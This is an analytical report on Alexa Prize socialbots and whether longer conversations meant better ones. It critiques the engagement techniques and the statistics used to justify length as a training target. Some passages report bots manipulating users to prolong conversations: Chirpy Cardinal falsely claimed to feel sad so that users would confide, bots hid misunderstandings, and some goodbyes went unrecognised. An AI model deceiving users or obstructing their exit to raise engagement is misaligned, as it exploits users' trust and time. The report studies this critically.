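The timing of the ratings also affected the teams' behaviour. In 2021 every team used some of its traffic for experiments that did not affect its ranking. In 2023 the teams spent much of the semifinals rebuilding their systems around large language models and screens. According to Johnston and colleagues, the teams returned their attention to user satisfaction as the decisive last 14 days approached.

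### Compared with XiaoIce's target

A chatbot that raised its CPS by stalling with bland questions would have done badly in the Alexa Prize. Annoyed users could give it a low rating, and judges in the finals could end the conversation. The grand prize required both long conversations and a high score.

The Alexa target also had an upper limit. A conversation passed once it reached 20 minutes, so teams aiming for the million-dollar grand prize had no reason to prolong it further. CPS, by contrast, gives credit for every additional turn, including those in XiaoIce's 29-hour record conversation.

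Most of the Alexa Prize's scoring treated each conversation separately, so Microsoft's long-term averages and count of active users were better suited to detecting the effects of repeated use. A socialbot with one hour of excellent material could have done very well in the finals even if nobody would have wanted a second hour. Neither system measured whether talking to the bot left people better off.

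### Whether anyone met the challenge

Sounding Board, Gunrock and Alquist all scored well below 4.0. Emora came closest, but no team reached a composite score of 4.0 in 2020, according to Emory University.

The published averages are less conclusive about the 20-minute condition, because a third of a socialbot's conversations could be short. A socialbot could therefore meet it with an average as low as two-thirds of 20 minutes, or 13 minutes 20 seconds. Sounding Board and Gunrock averaged less than that, so neither could have met the condition. Alquist averaged 14 minutes 14 seconds, so it could have met the condition only if at least two-thirds of its conversations reached 20 minutes and the rest averaged no more than 2 minutes 42 seconds. That is possible but unlikely, and Alquist's score was too low to pass anyway.

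Users may also have become harder to please. To compare one year with the next, Amazon sent a small share of users to the previous winner. In 2021 that bot's rating was 9.7% lower than at the end of the previous year's semifinals, equivalent to a drop from 3.7 to 3.3. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to rising expectations, though the bot's information was also out of date. They also say the 2021 entrants did worse than their predecessors partly because returning teams had replaced proven methods with experimental ones. The 2023 ratings were lower still, which Johnston and colleagues link to the public's experience of text chatbots built on large language models.

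Amazon's first prize was $500,000 in 2018 and 2020. In 2023, according to *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023), GauchoChat's team won $250,000 for the best overall performance and Stanford's team won $250,000 for scientific innovation, a new category that did not depend on ratings or duration. The 20-minute goal was still unmet seven years after Amazon announced the contest, though Johnston and colleagues wrote that socialbots were "significantly closer" to meaningful conversations of more than 20 minutes, with room left for improvement.

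## What Alexa Prize socialbots did to keep people talking

Alexa users could end a conversation with a socialbot by saying one word, so teams that wanted long conversations had to keep giving them reasons to stay. The best-documented attempts are Athena, from the University of California, Santa Cruz; Sounding Board, the University of Washington bot that won in 2017; and Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in the 2020 final. Their developers planned most of the conversation by hand. Machine learning helped the bots interpret what users said, and in Chirpy Cardinal it also wrote some of the replies.

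### Personal questions

Athena began by asking the user's name, then asked about hobbies, weekend activities and places the user wanted to visit. It used the answers to choose later topics. Once the conversation had settled on a subject, Athena could ask playful questions, either "would you rather" questions, which offer two choices, or open-ended questions about a hypothetical situation.

*Let's Get Personal* (Bowden and Walker, 2023) explains how the team built this feature. Crowd workers wrote 635 pairs of questions and answers on 14 topics, and the team edited the answers so that Athena would not claim to have a body. When the subject was food, Athena reminded users that it could eat only electricity. Following hand-written rules, Athena asked at most one question of each kind per topic, tried to match the user's answer to one it expected, acknowledged it, gave its own opinion and moved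 on.

*Athena 2.0* includes an example conversation about dinosaurs. Athena asks whether the user would rather travel by pterodactyl or brontosaurus, and the user picks the brontosaurus, saying they hate heights. Athena praises the choice, says it would take the pterodactyl so it could fly, and asks in the same message why dinosaurs are extinct. Later it asks how the user would survive alone in Jurassic World. The user suggests finding shelter, and Athena says only that it's a hard question before describing its own plan.

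The team A/B tested each kind of question by turning it on for 75% of users and off for the rest. The team counted only conversations of more than six exchanges.

| Group | "Would you rather": conversations | Rating | Exchanges | Hypothetical: conversations | Rating | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions off | 232 | 3.78 | 22.1 | 681 | 3.72 | 21.0 |
| Questions on, all conversations | 763 | 3.71 | 22.5 | 1,980 | 3.70 | 21.9 |
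| At least 1 question asked | 313 | 3.94 | 37.4 | 804 | 3.84 | 36.0 |
| At least 2 | 111 | 4.27 | 58.3 | 282 | 3.92 | 53.8 |
| At least 3 | 51 | 4.38 | 71.8 | 104 | 4.03 | 75.1 |

Bowden and Walker conclude that the questions improved both ratings and conversation length, based on the lower rows, where the differences are large and mostly statistically significant. But only the top two rows compare randomly assigned groups. In those rows, ratings were slightly lower and conversations slightly longer with the questions on, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

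The lower rows look impressive because a conversation has to last a while before Athena can ask several questions. Of the 763 conversations with "would you rather" questions available, 450 ended without Athena asking one, and by subtraction these averaged about 12 exchanges. Removing them leaves a group of unusually long conversations. The control group also contained long conversations, but the team could not pick them out and compared the selected group with the whole control group.

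The same problem affects the correlations. The number of questions in a conversation correlated with its length at .82 for "would you rather" questions and .80 for hypothetical questions. If a bot asked a question every 15 exchanges, a 60-exchange conversation would contain four times as many questions as a 15-exchange one, and the correlation would be close to 1 even if the questions had no effect on how long people talked. The correlations with ratings were weaker, at .17 and .10, and might also arise because people who liked Athena talked to it for longer and so were asked more questions.

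The tests do not rule out a small benefit. Each question took two exchanges, one to ask it and one to deal with the answer. The table shows that conversations in the test groups contained at least 0.6 questions on average, or about 1.2 exchanges. If the questions had added these exchanges without changing the rest of the conversation, average lengths would have risen by at least that much. They rose by 0.4 and 0.9 exchanges, differences too small for tests of this size to distinguish from chance.

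Bowden and Walker suggest that "would you rather" questions were associated with higher ratings because Athena could follow the answers more easily. It could repeat the word "brontosaurus" back to the user, whereas a survival plan might contain anything. This explanation is plausible, but the two tests ran for different lengths of time and had separate control groups, and the ratings come from the selected conversations.

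The evidence that people were willing to answer is better. Over 22 days Athena asked 5,113 of these questions, and about 88% of the answers let the conversation continue on the same topic. When Athena asked how to become more interesting, several users told it to ask more personal questions. Others refused to answer or became hostile. The published suggestions are only a sample, so they do not show how common the request was.

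Amazon had banned games and quizzes from the contest in 2018, and Bowden and Walker agree that a bot shouldn't pad a conversation by telling twenty jokes in a row. But they acknowledge that people could regard their questions as a game, and they hoped this would add to the appeal.

### Athena's choice of topics

When a subject ran out, Athena had to propose another. It kept a list of topics in order of how well they had gone in the past, and the developers calculated that order from the logs. For each topic, they multiplied the number of utterances it contributed to a conversation by the user's rating of that conversation, then added up the results:

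topic total = sum over rated conversations of (utterances on the topic × rating)

They then expressed each total as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. In June 2021, movies, animals, video games, music and hobbies all scored at least one standard deviation above average.

The formula combines the contest's two aims, but it can reward a topic for a long conversation that the user disliked. Twenty utterances about sports in a conversation rated 1 add 20 points, the same as four utterances in a conversation rated 5. Every utterance adds points because the lowest rating is 1. The total also favours topics that come up often. If 100 people each spend ten utterances on movies and rate the conversation 3, movies get 3,000 points. If 20 people each spend ten utterances on Harry Potter and rate the conversation 5, Harry Potter gets 1,000. In Athena's actual ratings, Harry Potter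 and comic books were among the best topics by the share of 4s and 5s, but neither was in the top five by total score.

The developers' A/B test of topic selection compared a personalized version of Athena with an older version that chose topics by general rules. It did not test the formula above. The personalized version chose topics using what people had said about themselves. If someone mentioned playing in a baseball league, it would give priority to sports, and if it had not discussed the user's painting, it could bring that up on a later visit. It recognized such remarks using a hand-made list of about 250 hobbies and the different ways people mention them.

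Over 22 days, the personalized conversations averaged a rating of 4.02 and 38.07 turns, compared with 3.85 and 35.07 for the older version. Both differences were statistically significant. The team again left out some conversations, but this time it kept only those in which Athena proposed a topic, in both groups, so the result is more trustworthy than the gains attributed to the personal questions. It could still mislead if personalization affected which conversations got that far.

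Athena could also keep a conversation going within a topic by moving from one fact to a related one. For movies, music, sports and television, it used Wikidata, a public database of facts and the links between them. After enough turns about an actor, or when it ran out of facts about them, it could follow a link to another person or thing. The developers wrote the sentences that presented these facts and had to choose the links they thought people would find interesting.

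### Sounding Board's supply of things to say

Sounding Board relied even more heavily on a large stock of material. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019), a thesis by the student who led the team, lists about 30,000 fun facts and 24,000 "amusing thoughts" from the discussion site Reddit, 23,000 trivia questions, 1,000 everyday tips and 452 jokes. The bot also collected news headlines every day. Software removed posts that were offensive or unsuitable for reading aloud and linked the rest to the people and subjects they mentioned. After each item, Sounding Board could find another on the same subject or follow a link to a new subject.

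Fang illustrates this with a conversation assembled from pieces of real ones. Sounding Board suggests robots, science or sports, but the user asks for Superman. The bot says it wonders whether Clark Kent's eye doctor knows his secret identity, adds a fact about an actor who played Superman, and asks whether the user has seen a 1997 comedy called *Superman*. The user says it was hilarious and names a favourite scene, probably the one in which Superman meets Lois Lane. The speech recognizer transcribes the name as "Lewis Leah". The bot says "Interesting", names the film's directors and asks whether the user likes them.

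As Fang notes, the bot continued as if it had understood. The user may not have noticed, and stopping to clear up the name could have been more annoying than the mistake. But the user was trying to share a memory of a film, and the bot's answer was unrelated. XiaoIce's fallback replies also hid a failure to understand, though they usually invited the user to continue. Sounding Board could hide the failure by offering another fact.

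Sounding Board also suggested topics throughout the conversation. If it had nothing on a requested subject, it proposed a related one. After a headline that mentioned self-driving cars, it offered advice about cars. Users could interrupt at any point, and the rules gave their requests priority over what the bot had planned. When a user interrupted a discussion of science to ask how many stars there are, Sounding Board answered and then asked whether they still wanted to talk about science.

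Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Sounding Board*, give some evidence on whether people enjoyed the topics they were offered. They compared conversations of similar length (36 to 50 turns) that were rated 5 with those rated 1 or 2. Conversations in both groups contained about four topics that engaged the user, but these made up 62.5% of the topics in the high-rated conversations and only 28.6% in the low-rated ones. The users who gave low ratings had evidently sat through many more topics that did not engage them.

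A large stock of material could therefore keep someone talking for 40 turns without pleasing them. The comparison is not an experiment, and the bot judged whether a user was engaged, partly from the kinds of remarks that a dissatisfied user would be unlikely to make. Even so, it shows why a team should not count a change of topic as a success merely because the conversation continued.

Gunrock, the 2018 winner from the University of California, Davis, also adapted its material to the user. According to Bowden and Walker, a later version used user profiles to help choose what to say next and to vary some discussions, such as fashion, by the user's gender. Gunrock's team had also developed a way to recover misheard names, and Stanford's team used a similar method. It converts names into codes for how they sound and looks for the nearest match, so that "four v ferrari" can lead to the film *Ford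 v Ferrari*. This kind of repair would lengthen a conversation for a good reason, because the bot could then respond to what the person had actually said.

### Chirpy Cardinal and the freedom to refuse a topic

Stanford's team designed Chirpy Cardinal to give users more say in the conversation. According to *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, the aim was to engage people on their own terms, "prioritizing their interests, feelings and autonomy". The bot could discuss any topic with a Wikipedia article, and hand-written patterns detected when users wanted to start, drop or change a subject. A module that had a good reply ready normally kept control of the conversation, but a user's request for a new topic could override it.

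The team's example dialogue, which is not from a real user, shows how the bot responded to resistance. The user has been discussing *The Matrix* and asks to talk about something else. Chirpy Cardinal says "OK, no problem" and asks about the user's favourite animal. A little later, the user tells the bot that it isn't very smart. The bot acknowledges the user's frustration and asks which musical instrument they would like to be.

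Users could reject a topic easily, but the bot treated this as a request for another topic, not as a sign that they might want to leave. This was built into how it composed messages. One module responded to the user and, if that response gave them nothing to answer, a second module added a new question or suggestion. The developers wanted every message to offer a "strong path forward".

The team applied the same principle to the part of the bot that discussed everyday life. Its replies came from GPT-2, an early language model that the team had trained further on conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and the other responds with sympathy. For each message, the model generated 20 possible replies, and the program generally chose one that contained a question. If fewer than a third contained questions, the team took this as a sign that there was no good question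 to ask, so the program chose a reply without one and ended that part of the conversation. The team kept these discussions short, at an average of 2.75 bot messages, because the model tended to produce nonsensical questions after a few turns.

Chirpy Cardinal's clearest evidence about what users wanted came from asking them. After an exchange of opinions about something like cats or pizza, it asked whether the user would like to continue sharing opinions. The team tested three ways of handling disagreement:

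| What the bot did | Users who chose to continue |
|---|---|
| Always agreed with the user | 58.7% |
| Heard the user's reasons, then disagreed | 58.7% |
| Disagreed, then let the user's reasons change its mind | 52.7% |

Users were as willing to continue after the bot gave a considered disagreement as after it flattered them, and less willing when it disagreed first and then gave way. The developers regard all three rates as high, but about four in ten users said no when asked to continue, even under the better policies. If the bot had never asked, some of those users would have been counted as engaged for as long as they kept answering.

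The team also learned that people tired of being asked to name things. A question such as "Where's a place you would love to visit?" led users to mention something new in 26.4% of turns. When the bot first named a place it liked and then asked, the figure rose to 32.8%. The developers thought the example took some pressure off the user, who had only a few seconds to think of an answer.

Users who raised unusual subjects seemed to enjoy their conversations more. Conversations that included a little-read Wikipedia topic had an average rating of 3.88, against 3.64 for the others. This supports the decision to cover as many interests as possible, but the comparison has the same weakness as Athena's question counts. A longer conversation touches on more subjects, so it is more likely to include an unusual one.

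Another experiment is harder to reconcile with respect for users' feelings, because people confided in the bot in response to a false story. Before asking how someone was, Chirpy Cardinal sometimes said it had been feeling down, missed its friends and was finding it hard to focus. In another version, it said it had just been for a walk and enjoyed the fresh air. Users gave longer answers when the bot volunteered an emotion, and negative emotions drew longer answers than positive ones. The developers suggest that an admission of sadness made people comfortable enough to reply honestly. They may be right, and many people had reason to want such a conversation in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when the experiment took place. Athena's team had edited out false claims like Chirpy Cardinal's, partly because users were quick to object to them.

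### What happened when users tried to leave

When a user said goodbye indirectly, such as with "good night" or "I need to leave now", Sounding Board gave a prepared response that thanked them for the conversation and told them to say "stop". Unlike some of XiaoIce's replies to goodnights, this did not tease the user or raise a new subject, but the user still had to give a command after making it clear they wanted to leave. The team may have wanted to avoid ending a conversation by mistake, since speech recognition was unreliable and "stop" was the word Amazon had told users to say.

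Sounding Board sometimes did not recognize a goodbye. Fang gives "I need to leave now" and "I'm gonna call it a day" as examples that the trained classifier took for ordinary remarks. Amazon had to approve each update to the classifier by hand, which could take several days, so during the contest the team wrote extra rules to catch such phrases. Until a rule covered a phrase, people who used it probably heard another fact or suggestion in reply. Fang gives no count of these cases, but no other team comes as close to reporting that people tried to stop and failed.

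Chirpy Cardinal ended the conversation when a user clearly asked to stop. If the user said something ambiguous, such as "do you just keep talking", it asked whether they would like to exit and stopped if they said yes. The question added a turn for people who wanted to leave, but it also offered a way out to people who had not directly asked for one. When someone gave an ordinary Alexa command, such as asking it to play music, the bot explained that they were talking to a socialbot and reminded them how to leave.

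Such commands may have come from people who had entered the contest by accident or forgotten that they were in it. Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Chat*, studied 8,650 conversations with one of the 2021 finalists and found that users addressed the bot as "Alexa" at least once in 38.9% of them. They say this tended to happen after an unsatisfactory reply, as people fell back on the way they usually spoke to the assistant. Most were probably trying to be understood rather than to leave the conversation. Soper and colleagues describe users as in control, free to stop the bot or change the subject without the politeness they would owe a person. Users changed the subject abruptly in about 4% of their turns.

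### Which techniques served users

A technique gave users something they wanted if they asked for it, chose it when they could easily have declined, or rated the bot higher with it in a fair comparison. It made leaving harder if users who wanted to stop had to do more to end the conversation. There is too little evidence to classify most of the techniques by these tests.

| Technique | Hand-written or learned | Effect on users | Main evidence |
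|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping or changing a topic on request | Mostly hand-written rules | Gave them something they wanted | Users asked for it |
| Matching topics to the user's hobbies (Athena) | Hand-written rules | Gave them something they wanted | Ratings and length both rose in an A/B test |
| Asking whether to continue sharing opinions (Chirpy Cardinal) | Hand-written | Gave them something they wanted | Over half said yes, and the rest could decline |
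| Telling users to say "stop" after a goodbye (Sounding Board) | Hand-written | Made leaving harder | Users had to give a second command |
| "Would you rather" and hypothetical questions (Athena) | Written by crowd workers and chosen by rules | Unclear | Most people answered, but neither ratings nor length clearly rose |
| Constant supply of facts and topics (Sounding Board) | Collected by software and chosen by rules | Unclear | Long conversations included many topics that did not engage users |
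| Carrying on after mishearing (Sounding Board) | Hand-written | Unclear | One example, with no comparison |
| Claiming to feel sad (Chirpy Cardinal) | Hand-written | Unclear | Users gave longer answers |
| Adding a question to keep the conversation going (Chirpy Cardinal) | Hand-written rules, with some questions composed by a language model | Unclear | No comparison with messages that ended without one |

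Athena's topic order is the only part of these designs that developers derived from conversation length, which they combined with ratings. Developers trained the other learned components on other signals. For example, they trained Athena's response ranker on about 10,000 utterances for which people had ranked the possible replies.

Ending on a question is probably the most important of the unclear cases, because it affected so much of the conversation. A question can show interest in the other person and spare them the work of finding something to say, but it also leaves them no natural pause in which to leave. Stanford's team could have separated these effects by dropping the final question for a random share of users and comparing their ratings and number of turns with those of other users. If they left sooner but rated the conversation just as highly, the extra turns had mostly come from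 politeness.

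## Whether longer conversations were better ones

Microsoft and Amazon both assumed that people talk longer when a conversation is going well. Many Alexa Prize users rated their conversations, so researchers could test this assumption by comparing the ratings with the lengths. Some found a strong relationship and others found almost none.

### The published correlations

These studies summarise the relationship between length and rating as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means the two rise together exactly along a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

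Amazon's researchers found the strongest link between conversation length and ratings. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* reported a correlation of 0.81 between each socialbot's median conversation duration and its average rating. A companion paper, *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018), reported a correlation of 0.575 between average conversation length and ratings for 15 bots over one month.

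University teams, looking at individual conversations with a single bot, found much lower correlations. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) found a correlation of 0.11 for Alana, Heriot-Watt University's 2017 finalist, and concluded that they could not show any relationship. Fang and colleagues found 0.14 for Sounding Board, and *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (2019) reports 0.18 for a bot in the 2018 contest. In *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) expected a strong correlation for Athena and were surprised to find 0.134.

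| Socialbots | Unit compared | Ratings | Measure of length | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 contestants | Bots | Hundreds of thousands | Median duration | 0.81 |
| 15 contestants, 2017 | Bots | One month of ratings | Average length | 0.575 |
| Alana, 2017 | Conversations | Over 100,000 | Length | 0.11 |
| Sounding Board, 2017 | Conversations | About 69,000 | Turns | 0.14 |
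| A 2018 contestant | Conversations | – | Turns | 0.18 |
| Athena, 2021 | Conversations | About 32,000 | Turns | 0.134 |

With tens of thousands of ratings, even a correlation of 0.11 between length and rating is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to help much in judging a particular conversation. In Fang's thesis, the correlation was 0.15 in a sample of 41,076 Sounding Board conversations. Given the spread of lengths and ratings, conversations 25 turns longer were rated only about 0.2 points higher on average.

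Walker and colleagues print parts of two conversations with the chatbot Athena that both lasted 41 turns, one rated 5 and the other 1. The users were students, because contest rules kept the public's conversations private. The student who gave a 5 talked about comic books and called one of Athena's facts "pretty funny". The student who gave a 1 said "i don't care" to a fact about the actor Scarlett Johansson and again to a question about the cast of *Black Panther*, and Athena then asked about that film's director. A third student stopped after three turns, when Athena asked for a name, and also gave a 5.

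The number of turns predicted ratings poorly, but Fang still calls it "a strong baseline", meaning that no other simple automatic measure had done better in earlier work. Even a model that used everything he could extract from the users' side of the conversation, including their words, reached a correlation of only 0.32.

### Comparing bots and comparing conversations

Amazon's high correlations and the universities' low ones can both be correct, because averaging over thousands of conversations removes most of the variation between individual conversations.

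Suppose three bots have average lengths of 18, 20 and 22 turns and average ratings of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2. Across the bots, the correlation between average length and average rating is 1. Suppose also that length and rating are unrelated among the conversations with any one bot, and that their standard deviations (typical distances from the average) are 25 turns and 1.5 points, which are close to the published figures. If we pool all the conversations, the correlation is about 0.007.

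In the figures from Amazon's researchers, bots with longer typical conversations had higher average ratings. The researchers took this to mean that longer conversations were more likely to receive high ratings, which is a broader claim than the figures support. The result is useful for choosing between bots, but it doesn't show that a given user would have been happier after ten more turns.

The quality of the bots could explain the pattern. Amazon's annotators marked incorrect, irrelevant and inappropriate replies, and the share of such replies had a correlation of −0.88 with ratings, slightly stronger than that of duration. These two correlations limit what the third, between errors and duration, can be. If Amazon calculated both over the same bots, it must lie within this range:

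(−0.88 × 0.81) ± √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.81²)) = −0.71 ± 0.28

The correlation between errors and conversation length is between −0.99 and −0.43, so the bots that made more errors had shorter conversations. A bot that understood people better probably pleased them more and kept them talking longer. This would produce a strong correlation between enjoyment and length across bots, even if length added nothing to anyone's enjoyment.

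The results across bots are also less precise than the number of ratings suggests. With only 15 bots, a correlation of 0.575 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The two Amazon papers also differ on which measure of length follows ratings most closely. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* found that ratings followed the number of turns a bot could sustain on one topic more closely than total length. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, the number of turns on one topic had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings, below the 0.81 for median duration.

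### Noisy and missing ratings

A weak correlation between conversation length and user ratings may be partly due to flaws in the ratings. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, asked annotators to guess how satisfied users had been in 929 conversations. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with the users' own ratings. The average of the annotators' scores for how satisfied each remark sounded had a slightly higher correlation, 0.28. If people who listened to the users' voices could do no better than this, a count of turns was unlikely to reach 0.8.

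Statisticians have a formula for the effect of such noise:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in conversation quality. If reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 between length and quality would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about what the university teams found. Nobody has measured the reliability of these ratings, so the true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.3, but the weak results do not prove that length and quality are unrelated.

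Many conversations had no rating. Users rated fewer than half of their conversations with Alana and 43% of those with Sounding Board, while Walker and colleagues put the share of users who gave ratings at about 20%. Suppose 60 out of 100 long conversations satisfy the user, but only 40 out of 100 short ones do. Half of the users in each group give a rating, except for the 60 who are dissatisfied with a short conversation, of whom only 10 give one because the rest just leave. Satisfied users then give 30 of the 50 ratings for long conversations (60%) and 20 of the 30 for short ones (67%), so the short conversations look better even though they satisfied fewer users. Missing ratings could also exaggerate the benefit of length if a different group did not respond, and the published figures do not show which happened.

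### Talkative users

Some people may talk for longer and also give higher ratings to whatever they talk to. Length and rating would then rise together even if longer conversations benefited no one.

Users' personalities may explain part of the link between conversation length and rating. Sounding Board could give users a short personality quiz, and Fang and colleagues found that extraverts talked slightly longer (a correlation of 0.075) and gave higher ratings than other people after conversations of the same length (0.199). If extraversion were the only link between length and rating, it would produce a correlation of roughly 0.075 × 0.199, or 0.015, about a tenth of the correlation they found. The quiz was short and its results unreliable, so extraversion's real contribution could be larger. Other traits, such as patience or a fondness for gadgets, may also matter.

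A better test would compare the longer and shorter conversations of the same person. The published correlations all pool different people.

### Why praise and complaints both increased

Shalyminov and colleagues also counted the turns in which users said something positive, such as "that's pretty cool", or something negative. Conversation length had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of positive turns and 0.49 with the number of negative turns. They considered the correlation with positive turns promising and used it to justify training a response ranker on length.

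However, as with the number of questions Athena asked, a longer conversation gives users more chances to make remarks of every kind. If all users praised the bot in 10% of their turns and complained in 5%, a 20-turn conversation would contain two compliments and one complaint, and a 100-turn conversation would contain ten compliments and five complaints. Both counts would correlate perfectly with length, even though the people who talked for longer were no happier.

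Fang avoided this problem by also calculating the share of turns that were of a given kind. The table shows how four kinds of turn in Sounding Board's conversations correlated with ratings.

| Kind of turn | Number of turns | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| User went along with the conversation without a negative reaction | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| User rejected a topic the bot proposed | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| User showed no interest in what the bot presented | 0.03 | −0.17 |
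| Bot negotiated what to talk about | 0.09 | −0.10 |

Users preferred conversations in which they rejected a smaller share of topics. By raw count, they seemed to slightly prefer conversations with more rejections, but only because those conversations lasted longer. A team that relied on counts could wrongly conclude that its bot should propose more unwanted topics.

Athena's results are more favourable to longer conversations. Walker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.216 between length and compliments but only 0.022 between length and complaints. Their models for predicting ratings used the share of turns that were compliments or complaints. If the correlations did too, compliments were somewhat more frequent in longer conversations and complaints were about equally frequent. However, their definition of a compliment was broad enough to include "oh really", which people also say when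 half listening.

### When mistakes add turns

If a user has three questions, a good bot might answer each in one turn, with another turn for the user's reaction, for a total of 6 turns. A second bot might answer the first question just as quickly but mishear each of the other two twice. Those two questions would take 4 turns each, so the conversation would last 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 turns. It would be two-thirds longer, but the user would learn nothing more.

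Satisfied users might also stay to chat. If 40% of the good bot's users talked for another 10 turns, its average would rise to 10 as well. One bot would then reach that average because some users were enjoying themselves, and the other because all of its users had to repeat their questions. A researcher could tell the two apart by reading the transcripts, but not from the turn counts alone.

Amazon's researchers recognised that misunderstandings could add turns to a conversation. They examined a random sample of conversations and judged the effect "negligible", but did not report how many they read or how many repeated turns they found. Heriot-Watt's team found that some extremely long conversations came from users "repeating themselves over and over". The team removed the longest 5% of conversations and those with fewer than three turns from its training data.

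These observations are compatible, since a random sample would contain few extremely long conversations. The correlations across bots also suggest that mistakes usually shortened conversations, because users gave up. Average length could therefore fall as errors increased, even while errors made the most persistent users' conversations very long. Errors were common enough to have both effects. *Conversational AI* reports that between 20.8% and 28.6% of replies were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate during the 2017 semifinals.

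### Ratings that rose and then fell

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* reports that average ratings for Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal rose with the number of turns up to a point and then dropped. The developers suggest that ratings fell because the bot had limited material and people became dissatisfied once the experience was no longer new.

This is consistent with the small positive correlations for other bots. Half of Chirpy Cardinal's conversations were over in little more than two minutes, so most would lie on the rising part of the curve. A correlation measures the linear trend across all conversations, so it can be positive even if the longest ones have poor ratings.

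Sounding Board's average ratings rose with length across all the groups that Fang and colleagues compared. Sounding Board had a large stock of material, so this fits the Stanford team's explanation. But the drop could also come from users who were stuck, like those Heriot-Watt found, or from the wording of the rating question, since someone who had enjoyed half an hour with the bot might not want to speak with it again.

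Amazon's data from the Alexa Prize somewhat support the idea that the novelty wore off. Users who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave an average rating of 2.8, compared with 3.0 for all users.

### Four things a long conversation may mean

A conversation may be long because the user enjoys it or finds it useful, because they cannot get an answer or cannot leave, or because they are attached to the bot and want its company even when the conversation is dull.

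| Cause of the length | Evidence that would identify it | Evidence the studies had |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | A high rating and a large share of turns in which the user goes along willingly | Ratings for some conversations, and Fang's labels for users' reactions |
| Usefulness | What the user wanted and whether they got it | Labels for bad replies, but no record of users' aims |
| Inability to get an answer or leave | Repeated questions and goodbyes the bot missed | Individual cases, without counts |
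| Attachment | Return visits by the same person over months | Very little from Alexa; only averages and a few cases for XiaoIce |

Researchers could tell enjoyable conversations from frustrating ones fairly well by looking at users' reactions, which were far more informative than turn counts when conversations were about equally long. Fang and colleagues compared conversations of similar length and found that users were engaged by a clearly larger share of the topics in the high-rated ones. The number of turns per topic hardly differed, at 4.0 in the high-rated conversations and 3.8 in the low-rated ones.

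Usefulness is harder to identify because it can make a conversation either longer or shorter. Someone who wants to know how many stars there are may leave satisfied after one turn, while someone learning astronomy may stay for thirty. Annotators could mark an answer as wrong, but they could not tell whether a correct one had helped. Even a rating of 5 could mean that the bot was useful, funny or good company.

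The Alexa Prize was also a poor setting for studying attachment, because users could not choose to return to a particular bot. Microsoft had suitable data from XiaoIce, because the same people talked to the same character for years. But the averages it published do not separate attachment from enjoyment. Microsoft's argument that long-term averages discourage stalling does not help to separate them, because an attached user keeps coming back.

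These causes can also overlap or change during a conversation. A person may start out curious, enjoy the first ten minutes, and spend the next ten trying to get the bot to understand a question. The turn count and a single rating at the end each combine all of this into one number.

### The freedom to stop

The best argument for length is that users could stop whenever they wanted. Walker and colleagues say this makes length a particularly sensible measure in the Alexa Prize. A person who talks to a bot for twenty minutes when they could have done something else has shown that they wanted to continue. Length is also available for every conversation and, unlike a rating, doesn't depend on how generously someone grades.

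Walker and colleagues tried to predict conversation length and ratings from information such as the topics and the kinds of remarks users made. Their best models could explain 86.5% of the variation in length but only 13.6% of the variation in ratings. They suggest that length may therefore be more reliable than ratings for training chatbots automatically. Length is less noisy, but being easy to predict doesn't make it a good measure of quality.

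A stronger argument that longer conversations were better is that people chose to continue them, so most long conversations can't have been miserable. Most people who were bored or annoyed could say "stop", and the short median durations suggest that many did. In one of Athena's A/B tests, matching topics to users' interests raised both ratings and length, so an improvement that people liked could also keep them talking.

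But we can't tell why people stay just from the fact that they are free to leave. A user who asks a question for the third time is choosing to continue because they still want the answer. Others may stay out of politeness, or because each new question from the bot seems to require a reply. Some tried to leave with an ordinary goodbye that the bot did not recognise, so they were less free to leave than they appeared. A person can also choose each turn willingly and later wish they had stopped sooner.

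Ratings could not capture such regret, because Alexa asked for them as soon as the conversation ended. The other measures in these studies came from the conversation itself. None of the studies asked users a day or a month later whether they had slept, felt less lonely, remembered anything they had learned or spent less time with other people.

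## Training chatbots on conversation length

Heriot-Watt's team trained a response ranker for its socialbot, Alana, on conversation length alone. Length predicted users' ratings poorly, but the team used it because it was available for every conversation, including the many that users had not rated. Other researchers trained chatbots by reinforcement learning and reported how long the conversations lasted, but most rewarded something other than length.

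### How Heriot-Watt trained its ranker

Alana was a collection of smaller bots that each proposed a reply to the user's message. Some searched the news or Wikipedia, one answered questions, and others followed hand-written rules to tell fun facts or keep Alana's statements about itself consistent. The ranker chose one of these replies.

Shalyminov and colleagues had more than 200,000 conversations from February to December 2017, with over 5 million turns. They seem to have counted each utterance by either side as a turn. By their rounded totals, the rated conversations averaged nearly 30 utterances and the unrated ones about 20. A ranker trained only on ratings would therefore have learned less from people who left early.

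The team scaled each conversation's length in utterances to a number between 0 and 1. It used replies from conversations above 0.7 as good examples and replies from conversations below 0.3 as bad ones, and left out the rest. The resulting dataset had 500,000 examples, half good and half bad. Each example paired a reply with the turns just before it.

The ranker was a neural network. Its first part read the reply and the recent turns word by word and turned each into a list of numbers. Every word carried a label showing whether the user or a particular bot had said it. Later layers combined these lists with other information, such as the sentiment of the reply and which bot had proposed it, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the network to reduce its squared error:

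loss = average of (score − target)²

For each reply, the network was trained to predict a value for the whole conversation the reply came from. Its loss on examples it had not seen was 0.139, compared with 0.199 for a simpler linear model trained on the same signal.

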